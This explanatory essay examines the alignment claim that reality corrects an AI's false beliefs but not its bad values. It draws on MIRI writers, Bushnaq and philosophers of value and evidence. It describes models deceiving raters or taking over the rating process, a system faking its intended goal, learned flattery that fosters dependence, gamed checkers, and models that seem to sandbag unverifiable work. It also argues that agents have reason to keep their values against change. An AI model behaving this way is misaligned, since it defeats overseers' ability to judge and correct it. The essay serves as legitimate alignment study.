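# Why physical reality corrects false beliefs more reliably than human sanctions correct bad values

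## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. One argument in the field is that false beliefs about the world lead to failures by themselves, whereas bad values cause trouble for whoever holds them only if other people notice the resulting behavior. If so, a capable AI system will keep correcting its own knowledge without help, but its values will stay wherever imperfect human training left them.

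Two engineers are each designing a bridge. One believes that a beam will carry forty tonnes when it will carry only twenty-five. The beam sags in the load test or cracks under the first winter's lorries, whether or not an inspector is there. She has good reason to find out why, whatever she is after, because a safe crossing, a prize and the next contract all depend on a beam that holds. The other engineer knows exactly how strong his beam is but does not care whether anyone gets hurt. He specifies thinner steel where the client won't look, and expects the bridge to last until he has retired. If it falls in year twelve, he learns nothing he had not already worked out. Only other people, such as an inspector, a licensing board or a court, can correct him, and they have to catch him first. Even then, they may change his behaviour without changing what he wants.

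The woman with the weak beam has a false belief, meaning an inaccurate representation of how the world is. The man with the thin steel has a bad final value, meaning something he wants, or fails to want, for its own sake. The sagging beam is an example of reality's feedback, which is the failed predictions and plans that follow from a false belief whether or not anyone is watching. Inspections, fines, lawsuits and lost reputation are sanctions, which here means any rewards or penalties people attach to conduct, including praise.

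### How training shapes a model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) with a fixed recipe for turning a text into a prediction of what comes next. Nobody writes the parameters by hand. Training begins with random ones, and a loss function scores how far the model's outputs are from what the training data or the graders call right. The training program then works out, for each parameter, which way to nudge it so that the loss would fall, and nudges it:

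new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the loss

That is one update, and a training run repeats it many times. Engineers call the procedure gradient descent. Nothing in the formula separates beliefs from values, so an update changes whichever numbers contributed to the poorly scored output, regardless of their function.

Developers usually train language models in stages. In the early stage, the model predicts text that people have already written, and its guesses are checked against the actual next word. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and updates push the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as writing a formal proof or a piece of code. At each stage, the model's parameters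 change in response to a signal, such as a rating or a test result. The formula for these updates does not include what the developers intended the signal to achieve.

Training is useful because its results generalise, or carry over to new situations. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the human brain as an example. People can do astrophysics, although natural selection never favoured any of their ancestors for being good at it. But good performance in training does not determine what will carry over. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues point out in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and will then behave differently on new inputs. The same problem arises with values. A model that tells the truth because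 it values honesty will look the same as one that does so because graders check, for as long as the graders check.

### Three statements of the argument

The best-known version is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). It is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that questions about what the environment is like and how actions will change it have something like a single answer, and that a simple training procedure pushes a model towards it. He writes, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A faulty method of forming beliefs also produces bad predictions, and the correction fits easily with everything else the model has learned about predicting. He argues that final values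 have no such single answer. A system could want any of an unlimited range of things, and many of those sets of wants are stable, meaning that an agent that reflects on its own set finds no reason to change it.

Yudkowsky does not deny that training influences values to some extent. He worries about a model that behaves well in every test case but would behave very badly outside them, because no test result would reveal the problem. His real-life example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for reproductive success, and it produced minds that went on to reach the Moon and invent contraception. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who reviewed the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), thinks evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons. He also reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace reply that people have not died out and mostly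 still want children, so evolution's result could be considered a success.

In item 22 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that ability spreads from one subject to another because a fairly simple core explains why minds work at all. He sees no comparably simple core to wanting what humans want. He adds in item 20 that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns those errors. In item 18, he argues that a high rating is never proof of good conduct, because a system can also get one by deceiving the raters or by taking control of whatever produces the rating.

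In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares gave the name "sharp left turn" to the expected point at which a system's abilities begin to work far outside its training but its good behaviour does not carry over. He compares ability to a well that many kinds of training slide into, on a slope that does not determine the system's goal.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote of reality "biting back" in an exchange about GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. Matthew Barnett had argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad almost as well as an average person, and that specifying human values had therefore proved easier than MIRI's writers once expected. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values, and Bensinger's reply relies on the difference between understanding values and caring about them. A flaw in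 reasoning that makes a system worse at economics will probably make it worse at biochemistry too, but a system can care less about human welfare without getting worse at either. So a developer who wants a system to model the world economy well can give it sound habits of inference and a few basic facts and let it work out the rest, but has no such shortcut for making it *value* a particular state of the economy.

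Another commenter objected that a loss function penalizes wrong preferences as strongly as false beliefs. Bensinger answered with an imaginary system whose builders want it to make as much diamond as possible. If it comes to want digits of pi instead, but calculates that making diamond for now will get it more digits in the end, it will make just as much diamond as a system with the intended goal, and reality will not select against it. Training might also get only partway, leaving a system that merely likes carbon atoms. Bensinger argued that a system with some general competence tends to acquire the rest, but that having part of a goal creates no pressure to acquire the remainder. The commenter was not persuaded, and reasonably replied that feedback can become more fine-grained as mistakes become subtler. For example, graders can keep marking down a model that has learned never to lie until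 it learns the exceptions.

Lucius Bushnaq published a more concrete version, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, on 19 August 2026. He works on interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings to find out what it is computing. He wrote the post at Goodfire AI, but the opinions are his own. The company wants to use interpretability tools to control what a model learns in training, an approach it describes in *Intentional design*.

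In Bushnaq's main example, the answers to logarithm problems in a model's training data nearly always begin with the digit 2. The model learns to calculate logarithms because it needs the other digits, but it also learns a strong bias toward 2 as the first digit. Later, when it has to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the bias produces a wrong number. That number conflicts with other results, or the code that uses it won't compile, or the code runs but describes the bridge badly. The model traces the error to the logarithm and recalculates it, this time ignoring the bias. It can do this without anyone grading its work, as long as it is trying to get the task right and can reason well enough to find the error. Bushnaq grants that a flaw large enough to impair this reasoning would not correct itself in this way.

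A flaw of the same origin could also affect what the model wants. Trainers might mean to teach niceness but use data that also reward a little flattery, so that the model ends up valuing both seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. The model may well notice this, but the flaw won't make its code fail to compile. If the model reconsiders this value at all, it will judge it by the other things it currently wants, and it might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or blend the two into something new. Bushnaq grants that the model could want to have whatever values its trainers intended, but replies that somebody must first have trained that wish into it cleanly enough for the wish to dominate its decisions.

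Bushnaq adds that even sloppy training can make a model more capable. If a developer means to have a model memorise weather data but loads the Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model still gains knowledge. Even cheating a well-made checking program can take persistence and skill, and so can teach them. Mistakes in the data meant to teach niceness bring no comparable benefit. Worse, a model with exactly the values the trainers hoped for would probably not tell graders everything they most wanted to hear, so it would score lower than one that did. Bushnaq argues from invented cases and reports no experiment, so whether real models behave like the one with the logarithms still has to be measured.

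### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, the three versions come to this:

1. False beliefs cause failed predictions and failed plans, whether or not any evaluator notices.
2. An agent with any goal gains by repairing the false beliefs that stand in the goal's way.
3. Final values have no such external check. An agent that wants the wrong thing may predict and plan perfectly well, and by its own lights nothing has failed.
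4. Human sanctions respond to conduct, and only to the part of it that people can see and judge.
5. A capable system can satisfy the signal without the intent. It can earn the rating or pass the test without wanting what the people behind it hoped it would want.

The conclusion is that as AI systems grow more capable and meet situations unlike their training, their knowledge will tend to become correct but their values will not. The usual slogan is "capabilities generalise further than alignment".

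The claim is a comparison, so single counterexamples, such as a superstition that lasts a thousand years or a swindler reformed by prison, do not refute it. It would fail if reality's feedback were about as patchy as sanctions are, or if sanctions shaped values about as well as failure shapes beliefs. The argument rests on premises of different kinds. The premise that values lack an external check is a philosophical thesis, related to the old point that no "ought" follows from an "is". It does not establish the claim by itself, because people who saw everything and judged it correctly could supply the missing check. The argument therefore also needs the two premises about human sanctions. These are factual, and whether they hold depends on who is watching and how good the system is at pleasing them.

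Some informal evidence already supports the premise about satisfying the signal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from an AI safety group, describes models that try to appear successful and often seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, where no program can check the work. The author found Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 much worse in practice than the company's reports had led him to expect. These are a user's impressions, and on tasks that are hard to check, it is also hard to tell low effort from low ability.

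### Correction during training and correction after it

Discussions of the argument often conflate two claims. Yudkowsky's item 21 is largely about training, when prediction errors lead to updates that change the model. The logarithm example is about the period after training, when there is no loss function and the model discovers its own mistake because a plan has failed.

The difference determines which objections matter. During training, developers can attach a loss to anything they can measure, including bad conduct, so the commenter's complaint to Bensinger is much stronger there than it is after training. A deployed model can still find that a bridge does not behave as calculated, but its values face only the sanctions people choose to impose, such as complaining, retraining it or switching it off. Someone could therefore concede that RLHF instils values as accurately as prediction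 instils facts, and still hold that small errors of fact left after training will fade while small errors of value persist. Someone could also concede that values go uncorrected after training, but reply that this does little harm if training instils good values to begin with, because those would persist too.

The importance of correction after training depends on how much systems learn by themselves. Byrnes describes open-ended learning as a cycle of producing ideas, selecting the ones that work and building on them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, could run this cycle because its simulator could always determine whether a position was checkmate. Mathematicians run it too, and could learn new mathematics shut in a building for a month with only pens and paper. The universe provides endless tests of whether claims are true and plans work, but Byrnes sees no equivalent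 for good and bad. Yet each cycle creates new options, such as technologies nobody had thought of, and the system has to choose among them using values that were never tested on anything similar during training. He suspects that many optimists are picturing today's practice, in which a person checks nearly every step, while the pessimists are picturing systems that run the cycle unattended.

Some writers reject the conclusion. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities, because it is easier to tell what people want than to work out how to bring it about. Others expect law and markets to cope with AI systems whose values are wrong. Barnett predicts in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that such systems will seek legal rights, take jobs and trade for what they want instead of seizing it. The economist Robin Hanson has likewise put more trust in good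 law than in shared values.

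## Why can evidence settle a belief but not a final value?

The premise that final values have no external check is much older than AI. David Hume defended something close to it in 1740, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Near the end, he complains that writers on morality move without warning from claims about what is the case to claims about what *ought* to be. He wants them to explain the step, because he cannot conceive how the second kind of claim could follow from the first. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, gives the usual short version, that you can't deduce an "ought" from an "is".

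Values can't be deduced from facts, but that alone doesn't distinguish them from beliefs. Past sunrises don't logically guarantee one tomorrow, yet evidence still corrects beliefs about the sun. Hume makes a more useful argument earlier in the same section. He holds that truth is agreement with the facts, or with relations between ideas such as those in arithmetic. Passions, his word for desires and emotions, don't describe anything, so there is nothing for them to agree with. He imagines seeing a fruit in the distance, wrongly expecting it to be delicious, and choosing a bad way of reaching it. Experience can correct both mistakes, because he can taste the fruit and can notice that he has failed to reach it. Hume thinks there is no third kind of mistake, so wanting something delicious can't itself be one.

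The modern illustration comes from section 32 of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which Frost (2012) quotes in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists have butter on them, but the man bought margarine. The detective should correct his list, but the shopper would be foolish to change "butter" to "margarine" on his, because his mistake was in what he bought. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, a term that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Anscombe (1998) uses for the same example. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire aims to change the world.

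Frost thinks the idea of two directions is hopeless. Anscombe was comparing a mistake in judgement with a mistake in action, and later writers turned this into a symmetry between beliefs and desires that doesn't exist. If a belief is false, the believer should give it up, but it doesn't follow that the world should change to fit someone's unfulfilled wish to commit murder. Michael Smith avoided the word "should" by describing what the two states tend to do. A belief tends to disappear when its holder sees that it is false, while a desire tends to last and to move its holder to act. Frost objects that some desires fade too, such as a desire that a car be red now. But the comparison between beliefs and values can survive without the symmetry, because it requires only that margarine in the basket is evidence against the detective's record but not against wanting butter.

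Evidence can still count against wanting butter in another way. If the man wants it for a cake but the recipe calls for oil, he will change his list when he reads the recipe. Anscombe traced such chains by repeatedly asking "Why?". In one of her examples, a man moves his arm to pump water, and pumps it to refill a house's supply. Evidence can overturn any step by showing that it doesn't lead to the next. A final value is where the chain ends, so there is no further purpose it could fail to serve. Evidence can therefore correct much of what looks like bad values. Someone who wants a neighbour dead because he believes she killed his brother may stop wanting it when he learns that she didn't.

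### Scoring a belief against the world

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for rain each day. One standard penalty, called log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that she gave to whatever then happened. Developers commonly use the same penalty when a language model predicts the next word of a text. If it really rains on 80% of days like this one, and she reports a probability of q, her average loss is:

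average loss = −0.8 × ln(q) − 0.2 × ln(1 − q)

If she reports 0.8, the true probability, her average loss is 0.500 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Her average loss is 0.693 nats if she reports 0.5 and 0.929 if she reports 0.99. Whatever the true probability is, reporting it gives the lowest average loss. If the true probability is p and she reports q, the slope of the average loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest when q equals p.

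The formula doesn't include the forecaster's wishes, so a farmer hoping for rain and a bride hoping for sunshine both minimise their loss by reporting 0.8.

A forecast can be scored against the weather, but somebody has to choose the standard for scoring a final value. The standard could be a panel's ratings of conduct, but a panel with different tastes would make a different value score best. Even then, a model that minimises its log loss on the panel's ratings acquires only an accurate belief about what the panel will approve of.

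### Why information helps a doctor and a poisoner alike

Low loss matters to an agent only if accuracy helps it get what it wants. Accuracy would help both a doctor and a poisoner who faced the same two unlabelled bottles, one containing medicine and the other poison, with even odds on which is which. Each would give a patient one dose, the doctor hoping to cure him and the poisoner hoping to kill him. If they guessed, each would succeed half the time.

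Now give them a test strip that is right 90% of the time, and let them dip it in the left-hand bottle. If the strip indicates medicine, the probability that the left-hand bottle really holds medicine is:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Both should now believe this. The doctor pours from the left-hand bottle and the poisoner from the right-hand one, and if the strip indicates poison, they swap. Each now succeeds 90% of the time. If a second, independent strip agrees with the first, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988. Both are then more certain about the bottles, but they still act in opposite ways.

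In a three-page note of 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes by the agent's own standards, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the result to earlier work, namely an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage.

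To prove it, let P(h, e) be the probability that hypothesis h is true and the observation turns out to be e. Let u(a, h) be how much the agent values the result of act a when h is true. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one act for all the possible observations, so its expected utility is:

without looking = the largest value, over all acts a, of Σₑ Σₕ P(h, e) × u(a, h)

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each observation separately:

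looking first = Σₑ [the largest value, over all acts a, of Σₕ P(h, e) × u(a, h)]

Let a* be the best act without looking. It is still available after every observation, so each bracket in the second line is at least as large as what a* would contribute for that observation. The sum of the brackets is therefore at least as large as the first line, which completes the proof. It is strictly larger unless a single act would be best whatever the agent observed. In the doctor's case, always pouring from the left-hand bottle contributes 0.45 when the strip indicates medicine and 0.05 when it indicates poison, for a total of 0.5. Choosing after the test contributes 0.45 in each case, for a total of 0.9. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state. Such a government can do at least as well as with any uniform regime, because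 it could choose that regime for every state.

The proof works for any u, whether the agent values recoveries or deaths. This is why the argument from section one, that agents gain by correcting their beliefs, applies to agents with almost any goal.

The theorem applies when looking uses up no money, time or opportunities and does not change the facts on which success depends. The agent must revise its probabilities by the standard rule used for the test strip, then choose by the same utilities as before. The possible observations must also exclude one another, and the agent must learn exactly which one occurred. Even then, the agent gains only on average, since one strip in ten will mislead the doctor. If a real test uses up time or money, or could not affect any decision, an agent with sensible goals may leave a false belief alone.

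Critics have found cases in which free information does harm. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography unless someone first tells her who the villain is, because knowing the plot changes the value of reading the book. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand and sixty unmarked positions. A glance can narrow the hand's position only to three neighbouring ones. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, and since two of those are even, it favours "even" by two to one. If the true number is even, the glance favours "odd" by the same ratio. Anyone who looks and then pays 60 cents for a bet on the favoured answer, worth a dollar if it wins, will therefore lose every time. Ahmed and Salow grant that philosophers disagree over whether this is the right account of what the glance reveals.

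*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to represent as single probabilities. By contrast, *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence.

These exceptions apply to the doctor and the poisoner alike, since learning the ending can spoil a novel for either of them. But they do show that "any goal" is slightly too strong, because some goals include not knowing something. Someone whose final value is to go on believing that his children love him has a reason to avoid finding out whether they do.

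### Judging new values by old ones

Suppose someone offers the poisoner a pill that would give him the doctor's values. If he refuses it and uses the test strip, his victim dies with probability 0.9. If he takes it, he will try to cure the man, who will then die only if the strip is wrong, which has probability 0.1. The poisoner wants the man to die, so by his current values he should refuse the pill. The doctor has the same reason to refuse a pill that would make her a poisoner.

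An agent with final values V chooses the act that scores highest by V. If it replaced V with W, it would choose the act that scores highest by W, which can't score higher by V than the act it would otherwise have chosen. A change of final values therefore can't improve things by V, the standard the agent uses when deciding whether to change. Good's proof gives the opposite result for evidence, because the agent's utilities stay fixed while its choices improve.

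The conclusion needs the word "normally" because the reasoning assumes that new values matter only through the acts they lead to. An agent might have other reasons to change its values. If a court would hang the poisoner unless he took the pill, and he wants to live more than he wants anyone dead, he should take it. A person can also have wants about her own wants, like a smoker who wants to lose the craving. And an agent might treat its present values as a rough guess at what is really worth wanting, or it might want to have whatever values its trainers intended, as Bushnaq considered.

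Friendship, parenthood and habit also change what people care about in ways they never chose, and no one first calculates whether the change would serve their old values. Likewise, a developer can retrain a model without checking whether the change would serve the model's current values. So values can change, and the argument shows only that an agent left to revise itself will normally have reason to keep its values, including the bad ones.

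### Can anyone read an agent's values from its behaviour?

If an agent won't correct its own values, somebody else has to, and that person needs to know what the values are. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether behaviour could reveal an agent's values. They were responding to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from what they do. This is difficult because people often fail to do what would achieve their goals.

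Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person with two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. They then assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so there is nothing more to learn by watching, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function could have produced it.

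Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with the observed policy. The one-line proof is that, for any reward function, there is a possible planner that ignores it and produces that policy. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler theory, often helps scientists choose between theories that fit the same data, so it may seem to rule out such a contrived planner too.

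But simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description of it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy, because each takes only a few extra instructions once the policy is known. In the first, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In the second, he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does at every moment. In the third, he wants to avoid everything he does and always picks the worst option by his own standards.

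Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if the true pair of planner and reward function fits someone's behaviour, so does the pair with both reversed. Suppose a man gives patients the right bottle nine times in ten. He may be a competent doctor, or a poisoner who usually picks the wrong bottle for his purpose. The description of the poisoner is longer only by a couple of minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to decide which he is. Using a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever a helper does, it will fall short by at least half the worst possible amount under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

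The account that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones, a claim that Armstrong and Mindermann support with arguments but present as a conjecture. That account has to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The formal results also depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

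They present their result as an instance of Hume's problem. To infer what a person wants from what he does, an observer needs an assumption about how rational that person is, and behaviour alone doesn't supply it. People make such inferences every day and often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind. We can still know something about what other people want. We can safely assume that few poisoners would fail so consistently, and an observer who could study a brain or the inner workings of a model would have evidence beyond behaviour.

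Behaviour can leave beliefs unclear too, because a doctor who gives her patient poison may have mixed up the bottles or may want to do harm. But the world can correct a false belief without anyone identifying it first. If she has mixed up the bottles, her patient gets worse, and she has reason to check them even if no one else knows what she was thinking. People who want to correct a bad value by sanctions have to work out that someone holds it.

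### Could there be evidence about right and wrong?

All this assumes that there are no facts about which final values are good, or at least none that evidence could reveal. But moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and some realists hold that people discover moral facts in much the same way as other facts.

Gilbert Harman set out the main difficulty in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks "there goes a proton". The best explanation of what she saw includes a proton. If you turn a corner and see children setting fire to a cat, you see at once that it is wrong. To explain your reaction, Harman argued, we need to mention the fire, the cat and your upbringing, but we don't need to assume that the act really was wrong. So the wrongness, unlike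 the proton, doesn't seem to help explain the observation.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people use moral facts to explain things all the time. Historians cite Hitler's depravity to explain what he did, and we naturally say that he would not have done it if he had been a decent man. Similarly, for the children's treatment of the cat not to have been wrong, it would have had to be a different act, without the needless cruelty, and then you would not have condemned it. Sturgeon also pointed out that the physicist needs a background theory to see a proton in a trail of vapour. If she may rely on physics, it is unfair to forbid the moralist to rely on any moral beliefs.

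Sturgeon is right that Harman's test is less neutral than it looks. A sceptic can still say that the children's delight in causing pain explains your reaction, without calling what they did wrong. Realists like Sturgeon answer that the wrongness of the act consists in facts like that delight, as the heat of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules, so the two explanations don't compete. If that is correct, evidence can bear on moral beliefs, and a thoughtful agent might well end up with true ones.

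That would not necessarily improve the agent's values. Hume wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." The poisoner could accept that poisoning people is wrong and not care, just as he accepts that it is illegal. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat moved to avoid it. If they are right, correcting a moral belief would also shift a motive, though perhaps too weakly to stop a determined murderer. But a sceptic can then ask whether the poisoner has formed a moral judgement or only an accurate belief about what other people call wrong, and a test strip cannot answer that question.

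Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) goes further by describing how experience could change what people want as well as what they believe. He imagines a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. The man is dehydrated, and clear fluids would do him more good. If he happens to drink some, he feels better and may start to want them without working out why. People's wants can drift in this way towards their real interests, which Railton defines by what they would want for themselves if fully informed and thinking clearly.

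Railton extends the idea to whole societies. Roughly, an arrangement is morally right if it would be rational from a point of view that counted everyone's interests equally. When a society neglects some people's interests, they become discontented, which can lead to unrest. The unrest puts pressure on the society's norms, which tend over time to include the people they had left out. Railton claims only a tendency, and a later section covers whether history supports it.

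This is the best case for something like reality's feedback on values, because the unrest comes from actual harm and people know they are hungry without an inspector telling them. But it is still a human response to conduct, so it depends on people being able to respond. Farm animals and people not yet born can't riot, and a small minority may be too weak to frighten anyone. Rulers may also end the unrest with soldiers or bread without coming to care about the people they rule. The rulers' grandchildren might come to care by growing up under fairer rules. That would be a real change of final values, but it would come more from upbringing than from evidence.

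Sharon Street challenged realism from another direction in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, such as the survival of their children. If our values evolved without any connection to independent moral truths, they would match those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. Street argues that it is poor science for realists to reply that our ancestors survived because they grasped the moral truth. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, which explains the caring whether or not it is true that children matter. By contrast, believing that there is a lion nearby helps you survive only if there usually is one.

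David Enoch answered in 2010 that survival is at least somewhat good, so a process that favours survival would push people's values roughly towards the truth. His reply works if survival is good, but that is a value judgement, and Street would say that evolution gave us that one too. Realists may add, with some force, that people can reflect on their values and remove inconsistencies. For example, a person who condemns cruelty to dogs may come to see that she has no good reason to excuse cruelty to pigs. But she could also become consistent by ceasing to care about dogs, and which change she makes will depend on her other values.

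### Values that ruin their holders

Some final values do, in one sense, carry a penalty that no person imposes. The Shakers, a Christian sect that settled in America in the 1770s, required all members to be celibate. They relied on converts and the orphans they took in for new members, and at their height in the nineteenth century they numbered several thousand. By the early twenty-first century only a handful were left.

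It would be odd to call this a correction. A Shaker who lived and died celibate had done what she set out to do. The sect shrank because too few people replaced those who died. The Shakers also let women lead alongside men and refused to fight in wars, and those values dwindled along with celibacy. Their decline doesn't show that war and the subordination of women are good. Conversely, a creed that required its followers to have ten children each and drive out their neighbours might last for centuries.

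Selection of this kind favours whatever persists, which is sometimes also good. A village whose members rob and kill one another will probably fall apart, so villages that last tend to have people who care about honesty and peace, at least among themselves. But the pressure is weak when the victims are outsiders who can't fight back. People can strengthen it by deliberately selecting for kindness and against cruelty, as breeders do with dogs and developers try to do with models, but the outcome then depends on what they can notice.

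A poisoner who drinks his own poison will soon die, but an engineer willing to build a bridge with steel that is too thin is in much less danger from his own values, because other people will be on the bridge when it falls.

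## When does reality leave a false belief uncorrected?

Good's theorem shows that an agent normally gains by looking at free evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that any evidence will be available. The doctor had a test strip, but most people find out whether a restaurant is any good by eating there, and someone who believes the food is bad won't go. So the premise that false beliefs lead to failed predictions and failed plans has exceptions. A false belief can keep its holder from testing it, do him too little harm to matter, concern something he gets poor feedback about, or make his prediction come true.

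### Beliefs that prevent their own test

Suppose a gambler can play either of two slot machines as often as she likes. She knows that machine A pays out half the time. Machine B really pays out 60% of the time, but she has never played it, and she begins by treating every payout rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s wins and f losses on B, her estimate of its payout rate is:

estimate = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

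Her estimate starts at one half. She tries B first and stays with it until her estimate falls below one half, which happens as soon as her losses outnumber her wins. If she loses the first game, her estimate drops to 1/3 and she leaves for A. If she wins once and then loses twice, it drops to 2/5 and she leaves.

Let x be the probability that her losses on B ever outnumber her wins. She may lose the first game, with probability 0.4. Or she may win it, with probability 0.6, and then have to drop from one ahead to level and from level to one behind. Each of those drops has the same probability, x, so:

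x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. She wins more often than she loses, so she has some chance of never falling behind, which rules out 1. The probability that she abandons the better machine for good is therefore 2/3, or 0.4/0.6. She learns nothing about B by playing A, so she can hold a false belief for years without seeing a result that surprises her.

If B instead pays out only 40% of the time and she starts with the same estimate, her losses are certain to outnumber her wins eventually, and she will leave. She discovers her mistake if she thinks too well of B, because she keeps playing, but not if she thinks too badly of it, because she stops. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Ordinary learning from experience can produce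 caution and resistance to change, which people often attribute to temperament or culture.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the result to learners who still choose an option they think inferior, but less often. They collect less evidence about it, so they correct a low estimate more slowly than a high one. Denrell also uses the effect to explain some discrimination. A manager who has one bad experience with an employee from an unfamiliar group may stop hiring from that group, and so never meet people who would have changed his mind.

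The gambler is short-sighted, because she always plays the machine with the higher estimate and ignores what she might learn from the other. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild considered a more careful learner, a shopkeeper who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each of two prices. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that such a seller does best by experimenting. Charging a price that looks worse may lose money today, but it could reveal a better price for every day afterwards. Rothschild proved that a shopkeeper who values later profits less than present ones can follow the best possible policy and still settle permanently on the wrong price, because after enough bad luck another trial no longer seems worth its cost.

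People can also keep one another in error. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define such an equilibrium as a situation where everyone acts in the best way given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are right about everything that actually happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. Suppose a clerk never contradicts her manager because she thinks he would sack her. He would in fact be grateful, but because she stays silent, she never sees evidence against her belief.

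Fudenberg and Levine (2008) contrast this with a government that adopts a new policy because of a false belief. The policy's results give the government evidence that the belief was wrong, but staying silent gives the clerk no evidence about hers. She can find out that she is wrong only by trying something she believes to be a mistake, and people may have to try such things many times before the evidence is clear.

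A false belief can also last longer when testing it takes more steps. A belief that lightning strikes thieves will not last long, because a single theft tests it. Under the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, some accused people could prove their innocence by surviving in a river. People could learn that the guilty drown no more often than the innocent only after enough crimes, accusations and river trials to compare the two groups. Where few people dare to commit a crime or accuse anyone falsely, there are few cases to compare, and hardly anybody will learn that the belief is false.

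### Errors that cost the believer little

The gambler's mistake costs her money, even though she doesn't know it. Other false beliefs do their holders no harm, and a few may help. The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for helpful ones in *The evolution of misbelief* (2009). One source of candidates is error management theory, which holds that if one mistake is much more harmful than its opposite, natural selection will favour minds biased towards the less harmful one. An animal that takes safe food for poisonous food loses a meal, but one that makes the opposite mistake may die.

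But the animal can be cautious without believing anything false. Suppose a mushroom has a 5% chance of being poisonous, and that poisoning does the animal 100 units of harm and a missed meal does 1. The expected harm from eating the mushroom is 5 units, so an animal with accurate beliefs should leave it alone. McKay and Dennett give the example of people who look both ways before crossing a road they are almost sure is empty, because they believe a car might be coming.

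The only kind of helpful false belief that survived their review was the positive illusion, an unrealistically favourable belief about oneself, one's family or one's prospects. Most drivers, including those who have been in hospital after an accident, think they drive better than average. The best evidence of a benefit concerns health. In a study of gay men with AIDS in the late 1980s, those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low, even after the researchers controlled for age, symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. But this is only a correlation. Some of the men may have accepted death because they sensed a decline that the questionnaires missed.

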